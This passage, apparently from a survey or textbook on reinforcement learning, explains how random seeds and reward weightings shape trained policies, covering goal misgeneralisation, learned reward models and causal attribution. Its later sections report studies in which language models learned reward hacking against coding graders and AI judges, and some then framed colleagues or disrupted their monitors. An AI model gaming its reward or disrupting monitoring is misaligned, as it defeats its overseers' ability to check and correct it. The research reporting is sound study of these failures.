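Weighted by their probabilities, these changes average α(1 − *b*) + α*b* = α, so the average update favours the better arm by the same amount whatever the baseline.

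Individual updates can still go the wrong way. If the baseline is −1, the worse arm's payment of 0 is one point above it, so drawing the worse arm makes the agent more likely to draw it again. Suppose θ starts at −1 and the step size is 1:

| Worse draws so far | θ | Chance that the next draw is also worse | Chance that every draw up to and including it is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
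| 1 | −2.37 | 91.4% | 66.8% |
| 2 | −3.46 | 97.0% | 64.8% |
| 3 | −4.49 | 98.9% | 64.1% |
| 4 | −5.50 | 99.6% | 63.8% |

The last column levels off at about 0.64, so almost two-thirds of runs never draw the better arm. If the first draw happens to be the better arm, θ jumps to 6.44 and the agent draws that arm 99.8% of the time from then on. In this example, the first draw or two nearly determines which arm the agent ends up favoring.

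Chung and colleagues give a lower bound on the probability of drawing the worse arm forever, for starting parameters θ₀ of zero or less:

(1 − exp(θ₀)) · (1 − exp(θ₀ + α*b*))^(−1/(α*b*))

In the example, the bound is (1 − e⁻¹)(1 − e⁻²) = 0.632 × 0.865, or about 0.55, which is below 0.64. However, the proof replaces a sum over draws with an integral that starts one draw too late, so the formula can give a number that is too high. For θ₀ = −5, it gives 0.9908, while multiplying the probabilities directly gives 0.9894. Starting the integral at zero fixes the error. This replaces θ₀ + α*b* with θ₀ and lowers the bound in the example to 0.40. The corrected bound is still above zero for every negative θ₀, so Chung and colleagues are right that a run can be trapped forever.

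Smaller steps reduce the risk because it takes a longer unlucky streak to trap the agent. With α = 0.2 and the same starting point, the probability of never drawing the better arm falls from 0.64 to about 0.20. Chung and colleagues simulated 100 runs of 200 draws at each of three step sizes, with a baseline of −1. The share of runs that settled on the worse arm was 5% at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

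Noisy updates alone don't explain why some runs fail to find the best policy. In an experiment on a bandit whose three arms paid 1, 0.7 and 0, baselines set half a point above and half a point below the minimum-variance baseline gave updates of equal variance. All 15 runs with the higher baseline found the best arm, but some with the lower one settled on the second-best. A low baseline makes most actions look better than expected, so the agent reinforces whatever it happens to try, whereas a high baseline makes most actions look worse than expected, so the agent keeps trying others.

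The same pattern appeared in a gridworld of four rooms. Two rooms next to the start contained goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the farthest room contained a goal worth 1. With the lowest baseline, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit, much like the parcel robot that stayed in its depot.

### What a better baseline guarantees

A baseline of −1 is unusual, since practical algorithms typically subtract an estimate of the expected return. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) proves that natural policy gradient with the exact expected reward as its baseline converges to the best action with probability 1 from any starting policy. In the two-armed bandit, the expected reward is *p*, so the worse arm always gives less than the expected reward, and drawing it makes the better arm more likely.

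With more arms, an agent can still spend a long time on an inferior one. Without a baseline, each draw of that arm adds about the same amount to its parameter, and the probability of drawing any other arm shrinks exponentially. With the expected reward as baseline, the arm's advantage shrinks as the policy draws it more often, so the probability of drawing another arm on draw *t* shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/*t*.

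An exploration probability of 1/*t* on draw *t* falls just slowly enough to keep the agent exploring. If the probability of trying another arm is 1/*t*², starting from the second draw, the chance that the agent never tries one is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…, which equals 1/2. If the probability is 1/*t*, the chance that it hasn't tried another arm after *N* draws is 1/*N*, which approaches zero as *N* grows.

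This answers the objection that training may be trapped forever, but escaping can take a very long time. Mei and colleagues simulated a bandit with 20 arms and very noisy rewards. The average reward was about 0.97 for the best arm and 0.95 for the second-best, and the policy initially chose the second-best arm 88% of the time. Its average reward stayed near 0.95 for about 8 million updates before it moved to the best arm. A researcher who stopped after 5 million updates would have seen a flat learning curve and could reasonably have concluded that training had finished.

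Under the theorem, the expected shortfall declines in proportion to 1/*t*, but the constant depends on how small the best action's probability becomes during training, which varies between runs and isn't known in advance. The proof also assumes that the expected reward is known exactly and that the policy has a separate table entry for each action in each state. Practical algorithms estimate the reward, and deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead of a table. For tasks with many states, the proof assumes that training can start in any of them. After finite training, a run's policy can therefore still depend on early chance events. Another remedy is to sample every action often enough, which Chung and colleagues prove works with any bounded baseline. Large tasks, however, may have far too many courses of action to try.

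### Behaviour in situations outside training

Runs can also earn the same score with the same behavior and still respond differently to unfamiliar situations. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on unseen data of the same kind as the training data. The models may have learned different rules that happen to agree on such data, so comparing their test scores would not reveal the difference.

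D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the training data favor the wrong rule. In one example, an image classifier learned to diagnose skin cancer partly from the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks were good evidence of cancer in the training images, so any model that made the best use of those images would have relied on the marks. Retraining with another seed should therefore produce the same fault, whereas under underspecification it can produce a different fault or none.

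Models trained with different seeds can have nearly the same ordinary test scores but differ on stress tests, which probe a model with unusual or deliberately altered inputs. Researchers found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. These were supervised models, trained on labelled examples, but a reinforcement learning agent can face the same problem when its training levels do not distinguish between two goals.

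More data can make models trained with different seeds more alike, at least in language modelling. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models that differed only in their seed. The predictions converged faster and more reliably for frequent words than for rare ones. After a period of divergence, larger models became more alike again late in training, but smaller ones never did.

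Policies that act identically in every state they reach may still differ internally. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained networks with different seeds to imitate one expert policy. They then used a model checker, a program that works through every reachable state, to confirm that some of the networks behaved exactly alike. These networks still relied on different input features, which comparing returns or return vectors in the original environment could not have revealed. Combining them into an ensemble gave more robust results than individual policies when the environment changed, which suggests that the differences matter outside training.

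### A correct reward and the wrong goal

In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, which earns the reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers moved the coin, trained agents usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

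Scoring the unwanted behaviour on the training reward helps show whether the reward is wrong or the training levels are ambiguous. A recommender system that promotes misleading titles earns a high proxy reward for doing so, so its proxy is wrong. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin earns nothing, so the reward correctly scores its behaviour as a failure. However, the training levels never separated reaching the coin from reaching the right-hand end. Doubling the reward for the coin would not remove that ambiguity, but moving the coin in some training levels would reduce it. In experiments, agents trained this way ignored the coin less often.

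A low score in a new level might also mean that the agent has lost its skills. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) addresses this by scoring agents on both the intended goal and the suspected substitute, which they were never rewarded for pursuing. In two maze games about finding cheese, agents from every training method did well in levels where the two goals coincided. In levels where the goals differed, the return on the substitute goal mirrored the return on the intended one, which indicates that the agents could still navigate but were heading for the wrong place.

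Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined how much the goals agents learn depend on the seed. They trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze, which cut a training run from 40 hours to about 40 minutes on a GPU. In the main experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line. The seed set the initial network weights and the training mazes. The researchers then gave each agent a choice between a line of another colour and a yellow gem in 1,000 test mazes.

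The same reward and training procedure produced agents with opposite preferences. When the choice was between a red line and the yellow gem, most agents went for the gem, and a few had no preference. When the line was green, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem, so the first result did not show that the agents had all learned colour instead of shape. Most remained competent, reaching an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random.

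The policies differ across seeds because the network receives red, green and blue as separate channels, and a screen shows yellow as a mixture of red and green. Agents could find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and nothing in training favoured one over the other. An agent that relied on the green channel would later follow a green line, which an observer might mistake for a preference for lines. In a version with black backgrounds, an agent's choice between green and red lines explained 56% of the variance in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line.

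Part of the behaviour remains unexplained. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel carries information about the line. They expected consistent preferences, but the agents split roughly evenly when given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem.

To look for rare behaviour, the researchers trained another 512 agents to reach a white line and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while navigating as well as the others. Evaluation noise is unlikely to explain this preference, which was measured over 1,000 mazes. However, the researchers found this agent by searching many measurements for oddities, so its existence is little evidence of how common any particular oddity is. If the true rate were 1 in 512, an experiment with ten seeds would have only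 a 2% chance of including such an agent.

### When the reward is itself a trained model

So far, every run has used exactly the same reward. When the reward comes from a neural network trained on human preferences, training that network also depends on random seeds, so repeating the whole procedure with new seeds changes the reward as well as the policy.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured the effect for several language tasks. They pretrained a network with five seeds, then fine-tuned each result on preference data with five more, which gave 25 reward models per task and network size. On held-out comparisons between summaries, the largest models agreed with human raters 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so this standard test barely distinguished them.

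The reward models disagreed much more when researchers used them to select outputs. In best-of-16 selection, a language model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time, for both summaries and helpful dialogue, at every network size. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially when the penalty for moving away from the original language model was small. The policy learned to produce answers that one reward model scored highly, including those it scored highly by mistake, and moved towards answers for which the human data gave little evidence of the correct score.

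McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested learned rewards by freezing them and training new agents on them from scratch. In a small gridworld, an agent earned true reward for staying inside one of two rooms. The original agent, which had helped collect the preference data, seldom visited the other room, so the learned reward there was largely arbitrary and sometimes falsely high. Some of the new agents did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

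This gridworld separates the two sources of variation unusually well. McKinney and colleagues calculated the best policy for each learned reward, with a small bonus for randomness, instead of training the new agents by trial and error. The failures therefore came from the rewards, not from unlucky exploration by the new agents. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they made ten reward-learning runs per setting and trained five new agents on each learned reward. Training the original agent for longer improved its performance but made the new agents worse, perhaps because the preference data then contained little except good running, with few of the mistakes a new agent has to learn from.

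Averaging several reward models reduces the problem when their errors differ. In the gridworld, every new agent did at least as well as the original one when the reward was an average of five models. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles beat single reward models, and that varying the pretraining seed worked better than varying only the fine-tuning seed. But averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share, so agreement between seeds does not establish that a learned reward is right. Policies trained on ensembles still wrote summaries that were too short when rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when rewarded for quality.

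### Training for consistent behaviour

Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose treating agreement between runs as a goal of training. They define the behavioural consistency of an algorithm as

average over pairs of runs *i* and *j* of [average over states *s* of *D*(πᵢ(· | *s*), πⱼ(· | *s*))]

Here *D* measures how different two policies' action probabilities are in a state, so a lower value means more consistent behaviour. The average covers the states that policies from this algorithm typically visit, so two policies can count as consistent even if they would act differently in states that neither normally reaches.

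Their method relies on randomness to keep policies close. Suppose each run estimates the return *Q*(*a*) from every action *a* in a state, and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(*Q*(*a*)/τ), where τ is a temperature. Let κ be any positive number, and set τ high enough that the two runs' estimates for an action never differ by more than κτ. For any action, the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities is

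[*Q*₁(*a*) − *Q*₂(*a*)]/τ − ln(*Z*₁/*Z*₂)

where *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are the sums that make each policy's probabilities add up to 1. The first part is at most κ by the choice of τ. The second is also at most κ in size, because every term in *Z*₁ is within a factor of exp(κ) of the matching term in *Z*₂. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of *D*, is the average of this logarithm over the first policy's actions, so it is at most 2κ.

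For example, one run might estimate the values of two actions as 10 and 9, while another estimates them as 9 and 10. At a temperature of 0.1, each run almost always chooses the action it estimates to be better, and the KL divergence between the policies is about 10. Setting κ = 0.5 gives a temperature of 2 and guarantees a divergence of at most 1. The actual divergence is then 0.12, but each run chooses its higher-valued action only 62% of the time. When the estimates converge, the temperature can fall and the policies can become more deterministic.

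A run normally has no access to another run's estimates, so Hussing and colleagues train two estimators within each run and use the disagreement between them as a substitute for disagreement between runs. They call this method Q-value Expectile Disagreement (QED) and tested it on 18 simulated movement tasks with ten seeds each. QED reduced the KL divergence between runs by about two orders of magnitude, and with a well-chosen setting it did so without lowering returns. In a running task, three ordinary runs began with a small hop, a walk and a medium hop, while three runs with QED all began with the same wide jump.

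More random policies would have a lower KL divergence even if their typical actions stayed as far apart. To check this, the researchers measured the distance between the actions themselves, which also fell. The strictest settings reduced returns by roughly 5% with one base algorithm and by more than 10% with the other. Learning was also slower, and consistency remained harder to achieve in tasks with many joints.

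Feng and colleagues similarly stabilised their language models by penalising movement away from the starting model on failed but correctly formatted answers. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the standard deviation of the admission rate across 20 runs fell from 0.189 to 0.089. Part of this drop came from slower learning, since an earlier checkpoint of the unpenalised runs, chosen to match the penalised runs' success rate, had a standard deviation of 0.139. At 7 billion parameters, the standard deviation fell from 0.28 to 0.09 and the model solved slightly more puzzles, whereas the smaller models lost some accuracy.

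Runs can agree on a bad policy. Hussing and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that does the same thing in every situation is perfectly consistent, so they also require high returns. That requirement would rule out a fleet of parcel robots that all stay in the depot, but it would not help if the reward were wrong, because the runs could then agree on a policy that scores well and does harm. A penalty for moving away from the starting model has a similar weakness, since it preserves that model's bad behavior along with the good.

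Consistency in the training environment is also weak evidence of consistency in new situations. The maze agents all learned to walk to the yellow line, so they would probably have seemed highly consistent in the training mazes. Their behavior differed only when the researchers had them choose between a green line and a yellow gem.

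## Attributing a behaviour to the reward

Training runs with the same reward can produce very different behaviour, so a single misbehaving run is weak evidence about that reward. Suppose the parcel company trains one robot with a collision penalty of 10 points, and it sprints across the courtyard. The company then trains another with a penalty of 60, and it moves slowly and stops for people. These two runs support only the weakest interpretation of the claim that the higher penalty made the robot careful.

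Let *Y*(*w*, *s*) be the outcome of a run with weighting *w* and seed *s*. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, uses the same notation to compare policies in a simulated economy. Here *Y* is 1 if the finished policy shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and *p*(*w*) is the share of seeds for which *Y*(*w*, *s*) = 1. The notation assumes that *s* fixes every random event in the run. The seed alone doesn't do this on ordinary GPUs, so *s* has to stand for the seed plus any randomness from the hardware.

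### Four claims about a reward

| Claim | In symbols | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The reward permits the behaviour | *Y*(*w*, *s*) = 1 for at least one seed | One run, checked carefully |
| The reward makes the behaviour likely | *p*(*w*) is high | Many runs on *w* |
| Changing the weighting changes the behaviour's probability | *p*(*w*′) differs from *p*(*w*) | Many runs on each weighting, with everything else equal |
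| This run misbehaved because of the reward | *Y*(*w*, *s*) = 1, but *Y*(*w*′, *s*) = 0 | The same run over again with another reward, which nobody can quite carry out |

One run can establish only that a reward permits a behaviour. In a side experiment, *Why2Speak* trained a model to decide when to speak up in a group conversation, with 1 point for a correct decision, 0 for speaking needlessly and −0.5 for missing a moment when it should have spoken. Training cut the share of those moments missed from 57.9% to 15.8%, and the trained model still wrote out its reasoning every time. But it spoke at 79% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. The paper had only one run and presents the result as an existence claim.

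Finding a flaw in the reward doesn't establish that a model learned to exploit it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in the AI judge that supplied the reward. Models learned to exploit a bias towards certain words and a bias towards self-praise on both of the datasets tested. But no hacking emerged from a bias about tone on one dataset, or from a bias about format on the other, even though anyone inspecting the judge would have found a loophole in those cases too.

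How likely a behaviour is depends on *p*(*w*), and one run is a single draw from it. If a reward leads to reckless driving in one run out of five, most researchers who train a single robot will not see it, and the rest may take it for the usual result.

Comparing reward weightings with one run each is unreliable, because the runs often differ by chance. If half of all runs misbehave under each weighting, only one of the two runs will misbehave 50% of the time, and if a fifth misbehave, this will happen 32% of the time.

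The claim about a particular run is the hardest to support, even with unlimited computing power. Suppose that, out of every ten seeds, six lead to misbehaviour under weighting A and three under weighting B. If the three are among the six, half of A's failures would also have happened under B. If the three are among the other four, B would have prevented all of A's failures but caused three new ones. The chance that a given failure under A was due to choosing A instead of B is therefore between 50% and 100%. Separately seeded runs cannot narrow this range, because they measure only the two failure rates. The answer also depends on which weighting A is compared with, since a failure that B would have prevented might still have happened under a third weighting.

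### Why averages mislead near a switch point

Seeds often cause the most trouble where the weighting matters most. In the three-policy example, the balanced robot (true return 8) and the reckless one (true return 2) tie when the weight on speed is 2/3. A real learner will sometimes pick the wrong one of two policies, and more often when their scores are close. As an invented model of this, let the probability that a run ends with the reckless policy be 1/(1 + exp(−(9*w* − 6)/0.3)), where 9*w* − 6 is the difference between the two weighted returns:

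| Weight on speed | Runs that end reckless | Mean true return | Standard deviation over runs | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 12% | 7.3 | 1.9 | 21% |
| 0.64 | 31% | 6.1 | 2.8 | 43% |
| 2/3 | 50% | 5.0 | 3.0 | 50% |
| 0.70 | 73% | 3.6 | 2.7 | 39% |
| 0.75 | 92% | 2.5 | 1.6 | 14% |

Every robot in this table has a true return of 8 or 2, so an engineer who read the mean of 5.0 at the switch point as "moderately safe" would be wrong about all of them. The share of runs that end in each behaviour is more useful than the mean.

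An engineer who trained one robot with a weight of 0.64 on speed and another with a weight of 0.70 would see the true return fall from 8 to 2 about half the time. In 41% of cases the two robots would behave alike, and in 8% the heavier weight would appear to have made the robot safer.

Two-peaked results also occur in practice. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* reports 1,000 runs on the mountain-car problem using DQN, an algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate the return from each action. The average return was about −425, but most agents scored around −450 and a smaller group around −250. All 1,000 agents had the same reward, so two peaks do not prove that a weighting is close to a switch point. They can also arise when training gets stuck in different places.

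### The same seed under two rewards

A common way to reduce seed variation is to use the same seeds for both weightings and compare the runs in pairs. Whether this helps depends on how closely the paired outcomes move together. For *n* pairs, Sharma shows that

variance with shared seeds = variance with separate seeds − (2/*n*) · Cov(*Y*(*w*′, *s*), *Y*(*w*, *s*))

If the covariance is zero, pairing gains nothing. If it is negative, pairing makes the estimated difference less precise.

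Pairing worked very well in Sharma's own experiment. A simulated government learned a tax policy for 100 households, and in one condition it could also pay a universal basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, outcomes with and without basic income had correlations between 0.68 and 0.99. Under one objective, basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by an estimated 0.039. The 95% confidence interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to +0.018 without it.

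Sharma suggests that training settles into one of a few kinds of fiscal policy, that the seed largely determines which, and that adding basic income adjusts the policy only locally. Near a switch point, changing the weighting should instead move runs from one kind of policy to another. Sharma's comparison also kept the government's objective the same in both conditions, so it's a poor guide to how well seeds match when the reward itself changes.

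Two runs with the same seed start from the same network and may see the same first batch of data, but they start to separate after the first update that differs. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of image classifiers with identical starting weights, data order and other random choices, except for one small disturbance. Changing a single weight at the start of training led the two copies to different solutions, but the same disturbance had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training.

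Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, so a match may last longer when researchers fine-tune a language model. For some language tasks, however, more pretraining made fine-tuning less stable. The experiments also used supervised learning, where both copies keep seeing the same data. In reinforcement learning, a new coefficient can disturb every update, and the agent collects different data as soon as it acts differently.

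Using one generator for all the random numbers can also break the match between runs under two reward weightings. A robot that takes longer trips uses more of the numbers, so its next trip starts with different pedestrians. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends separate generators for the agent and the environment. Also resetting the environment's generator at the start of each episode would make the hundredth trip begin with the same pedestrians under both weightings.

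Changing a reward coefficient sometimes has no effect on training. With two answers per question, GRPO gives the same advantages whenever the same answer ranks higher, so a change of coefficient that never reverses a ranking leaves every update unchanged. On deterministic hardware, runs with the old and new coefficients then produce the same network. Their identical behaviour results from the normalisation rule and is not evidence that the model is robust to changes in the reward.

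Suppose seed 1 produces a sprinter at a penalty of 10 and a careful robot at 60. Before blaming the low penalty for that sprinter, the engineers should rerun seed 1 with a penalty of 10.001. If this robot is careful too, almost any disturbance might have changed the result, and the extra 50 points may have had nothing to do with it. They could also continue the original run from a copy saved before the behaviour appeared, several times under each penalty, with fresh random choices each time. This estimates the probability of misbehaviour from that point on under each reward, which is probably the closest anyone can get to a causal claim about one run.

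### Three runs against three

The main comparison in *Why2Speak* illustrates most of these problems with six numbers. The accuracy reward pays 1 point when the model correctly chooses between speaking and staying silent. The faithfulness reward adds a bonus intended to make the model rely on its written reasoning:

*r* = (1 if the decision is correct, otherwise 0) × (1 + 0.3 · *dep*)

Here *dep* is 1 if the model decides differently after finishing its reasoning than it does when the researchers cut the reasoning off partway.

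The researchers compared two ways of interfering with the reasoning. Cutting it off halfway changed 27.7% of the untrained model's decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. The difference, +0.126, is the dependence gap. A positive gap means that keeping half of the real reasoning changes fewer decisions than using filler, so the content of the reasoning has some influence.

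The appendix gives the gap for each training run. The *p*-values come from a test on individual conversations. Each *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least as far from zero as the observed one if truncation and filler were equally disruptive.

| Seed | Accuracy reward | *p* | Faithfulness reward | *p* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.046 | 0.020 | +0.080 | 0.00012 | +0.034 |
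| 2 | −0.070 | 0.0015 | +0.110 | 0.0000087 | +0.180 |
| 3 | +0.110 | 0.00000025 | +0.063 | 0.0013 | −0.047 |
| Mean | +0.029 | | +0.084 | | +0.056 |

The results of all six runs are significant at the usual 0.05 level, including those of two accuracy runs that have opposite signs. These can both hold because each *p*-value accounts for evaluation noise in one finished policy but not for variation between runs.

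For a claim about the rewards, each run counts as one observation. The standard deviations over runs are 0.091 for accuracy and 0.024 for faithfulness, so the standard error of the difference between the means is

√(0.091²/3 + 0.024²/3) ≈ 0.054

The observed difference of 0.056 is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. These runs don't establish whether the bonus raised the dependence gap, because so few runs are compatible both with no effect and with a benefit several times as large.

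Pairing the runs by seed number raises the standard error to 0.066, because seed 2 gave the lowest accuracy result and the highest faithfulness result, which makes the covariance negative. Three pairs are too few to tell whether this is more than coincidence, but they show no sign that a shared seed made the runs alike.

Comparing the trained models with the untrained model is more informative. All six trained models have a smaller dependence gap than the untrained model's +0.126, including the three that received a bonus for depending on their reasoning. The untrained figure is also subject to evaluation noise, which affects all six comparisons alike, but there is no sign that the bonus increased dependence. *Why2Speak* gives a plausible reason. A model receives the bonus whenever cutting its reasoning short changes its decision, and much of that change comes from disrupting the format.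 The model can therefore earn the bonus by becoming more sensitive to whether there is any reasoning at all, without depending more on its content.

### One reward, several algorithms

The behaviour a reward makes likely also depends on the algorithm and its settings. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using a small grid called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Its true performance is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

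The researchers trained ten agents on each reward and ranked the rewards by true performance, added up over the whole of training. They then changed one setting, ranked the rewards again, and compared the rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relationship:

| What changed | Rewards ranked | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
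| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, five other pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.11 means that a reward that beats another at the first learning rate has only about a 55% chance of beating it at the second.

Seed variation does not explain the largest reversals. One reward gives 0.1 points for each step when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty and deducts 1 point for every other step. In 1,000 further runs with this reward, performance averaged about 94,000 with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 with 0.99. With another reward, performance in the original ten runs averaged 232,055 for the algorithm DDQN and 107 for A2C. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The difference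 remained but shrank by almost half, as expected when an extreme case is selected and rerun.

The correlations probably overstate how much the rankings disagree. Averages over ten runs are noisy, and noise lowers a correlation even when the underlying orders match. The correlations should be compared with the correlation between two batches of runs that differ only in their seeds. The discount factor is also part of the return, so changing it can change which policy is best, whereas changing the learning rate or algorithm cannot. And because the score covers all of training, it depends on how fast the agent learns as well as how good the final policy is. Even so, finding that weighting A works better than weighting B with PPO gives little reason to expect the same with DDQN.

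### Does cheating in training cause wider misbehaviour?

Attribution is especially hard when the behaviour appears in situations very different from the training task. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that language models that learned reward hacking on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests, a pattern called emergent misalignment. Two attempts to reproduce it in 2026 got different results.

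Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, worked at the UK AI Security Institute with open models: two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS. They trained them on programming problems with three loopholes. The models learned about the loopholes from a prompt that described them and asked the model not to use them, from about 70,000 invented documents used in earlier training, or from both. Cheating was common, although neither GPT-OSS model learned to cheat from the documents alone. The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent:

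| Model | Source of knowledge | Seed | Average misalignment | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Documents | 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B | Documents | 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 7B | Documents and prompt | 1 | 10.1% | 44% | 2% |
| Olmo 7B | Documents and prompt | 2 | 14.8% | 71% | 3% |
| Olmo 32B | Documents | 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B | Documents | 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

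With seed 1 alone, adding the prompt would seem to cut the 7B model's rate of framing a colleague from 65% to 44%, but with seed 2 alone, it would seem to raise the rate from 39% to 71%. The averages over the two seeds are close, at 52% without the prompt and 57.5% with it.

The choice of checkpoint may explain some of this spread. For most runs, the researchers chose a checkpoint by hand, just after cheating peaked. They also saw an Olmo 32B run learn to cheat, collapse to almost no reward and then learn to cheat again, so the measured behaviour can depend heavily on which checkpoint they measure. Fixing the checkpoint, or the rule for choosing it, in advance would remove this ambiguity from *Y*.

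The experiment's most useful feature is a control group of models that went through the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed. This separates the effect of cheating from the effect of reinforcement learning in general. In the documents-only setting, Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned than its control. Olmo 7B had the highest rates of misalignment, but the evidence that cheating caused them is weaker because its control also drifted towards misalignment. For Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B, training on the documents raised misalignment before reinforcement learning began, so the reward can't have caused that part of the increase.

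The other attempt trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a wider variety of coding environments, without telling them about any loopholes. Both models found ways to cheat, and they also cheated on some unfamiliar tasks. Yet they scored close to zero on MacDiarmid and colleagues' misalignment tests, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted its monitor, which it had also done before training.

The two results conflict less than they seem. GPT-OSS-120B is the only model in both projects, and Golechha and colleagues also found little increase in misalignment when it learned to cheat from the prompt. Most of the misalignment they found was in Olmo models, which the other project didn't test. The projects also differed in their environments, training settings, graders and how the models learned about the loopholes, so nobody can yet attribute the different results to any one factor. Training Olmo on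 the more varied environments would be informative.

Together, the experiments suggest that rewarding cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour in some models, but they provide little evidence that it usually does. Published cases may also overstate how often this happens if teams write up the runs that go wrong and leave out the rest.

### Diagnostics

The cheapest check needs no new training if the researchers already have a well-behaved policy, perhaps from another seed or a hand-written rule. They score it and the misbehaving policy on the proxy, over the same test episodes:

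| Result | Likely explanation | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
| The bad policy scores higher | The reward ranks the two policies wrongly | The reward |
| The good policy scores higher | Training failed to find the good policy or to keep it | Exploration, training time or the starting policy |
| The scores nearly tie | The reward barely separates them, so seeds may decide | Add a term that separates them |

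The robot that stayed in its depot belongs in the middle row, because the service road scores higher than staying there under weighting B. The weighting may still have contributed to the behaviour. If penalties for early collisions led the robot to stay put, a lower penalty would have made this behaviour rarer, even though the reward ranked the policies correctly.

Starting a new run from the good policy can help separate these explanations. If training on the proxy repeatedly turns it into the bad policy, the reward or the update rule is probably the cause. If the policy remains good, the evidence is weaker, because training may have failed to find a policy that scores higher.

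In a small environment, researchers can compute the best policy directly instead of training one. Value iteration starts with a guess at the value of every state. Each sweep through the states then replaces every value with the highest expected sum of immediate reward and discounted next-state value that any action gives. A sweep multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ, so with γ = 0.99, about 460 sweeps reduce it to 1% or less of its original size.

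Booth and colleagues used this method to check rewards that 30 people with reinforcement learning experience had written for Hungry Thirsty. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 points per step, even though the reward seems to rank the states sensibly. An agent that did this would have learned the optimal policy for the reward it was given, so training with a new seed would not fix the behaviour.

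A reward that passes this check in one layout can fail in another. Of the 30 final rewards, 83% led to the intended behaviour with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 47% also did so with them in opposite corners. When the full task is too large, running value iteration on a miniature version can still expose mistakes like the one behind the drinking agent, although the switch points may differ from those of the full task.

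Repeating the same reward with new seeds provides a null, the range of differences to expect when only the seed changes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) at first compared training recipes for a language model as if a second run of the same recipe would give the same score. When the seed was varied, the variance between runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that error bars usually cover. In *Why2Speak*, any two runs with the accuracy reward differ by at least 0.064, which is more than the difference of 0.034 between the two rewards at seed 1.

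Researchers should also put equal effort into tuning each weighting. Multiplying every coefficient by ten leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but without normalisation it makes the updates ten times larger, so a learning rate that works for one version may fail for the other. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes a case where DQN looked much worse than another algorithm on a lunar-landing task until the researchers replaced its default settings with ones tuned for that task. They recommend to try the same number of settings for each method, and to test the chosen settings on new seeds because the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is.

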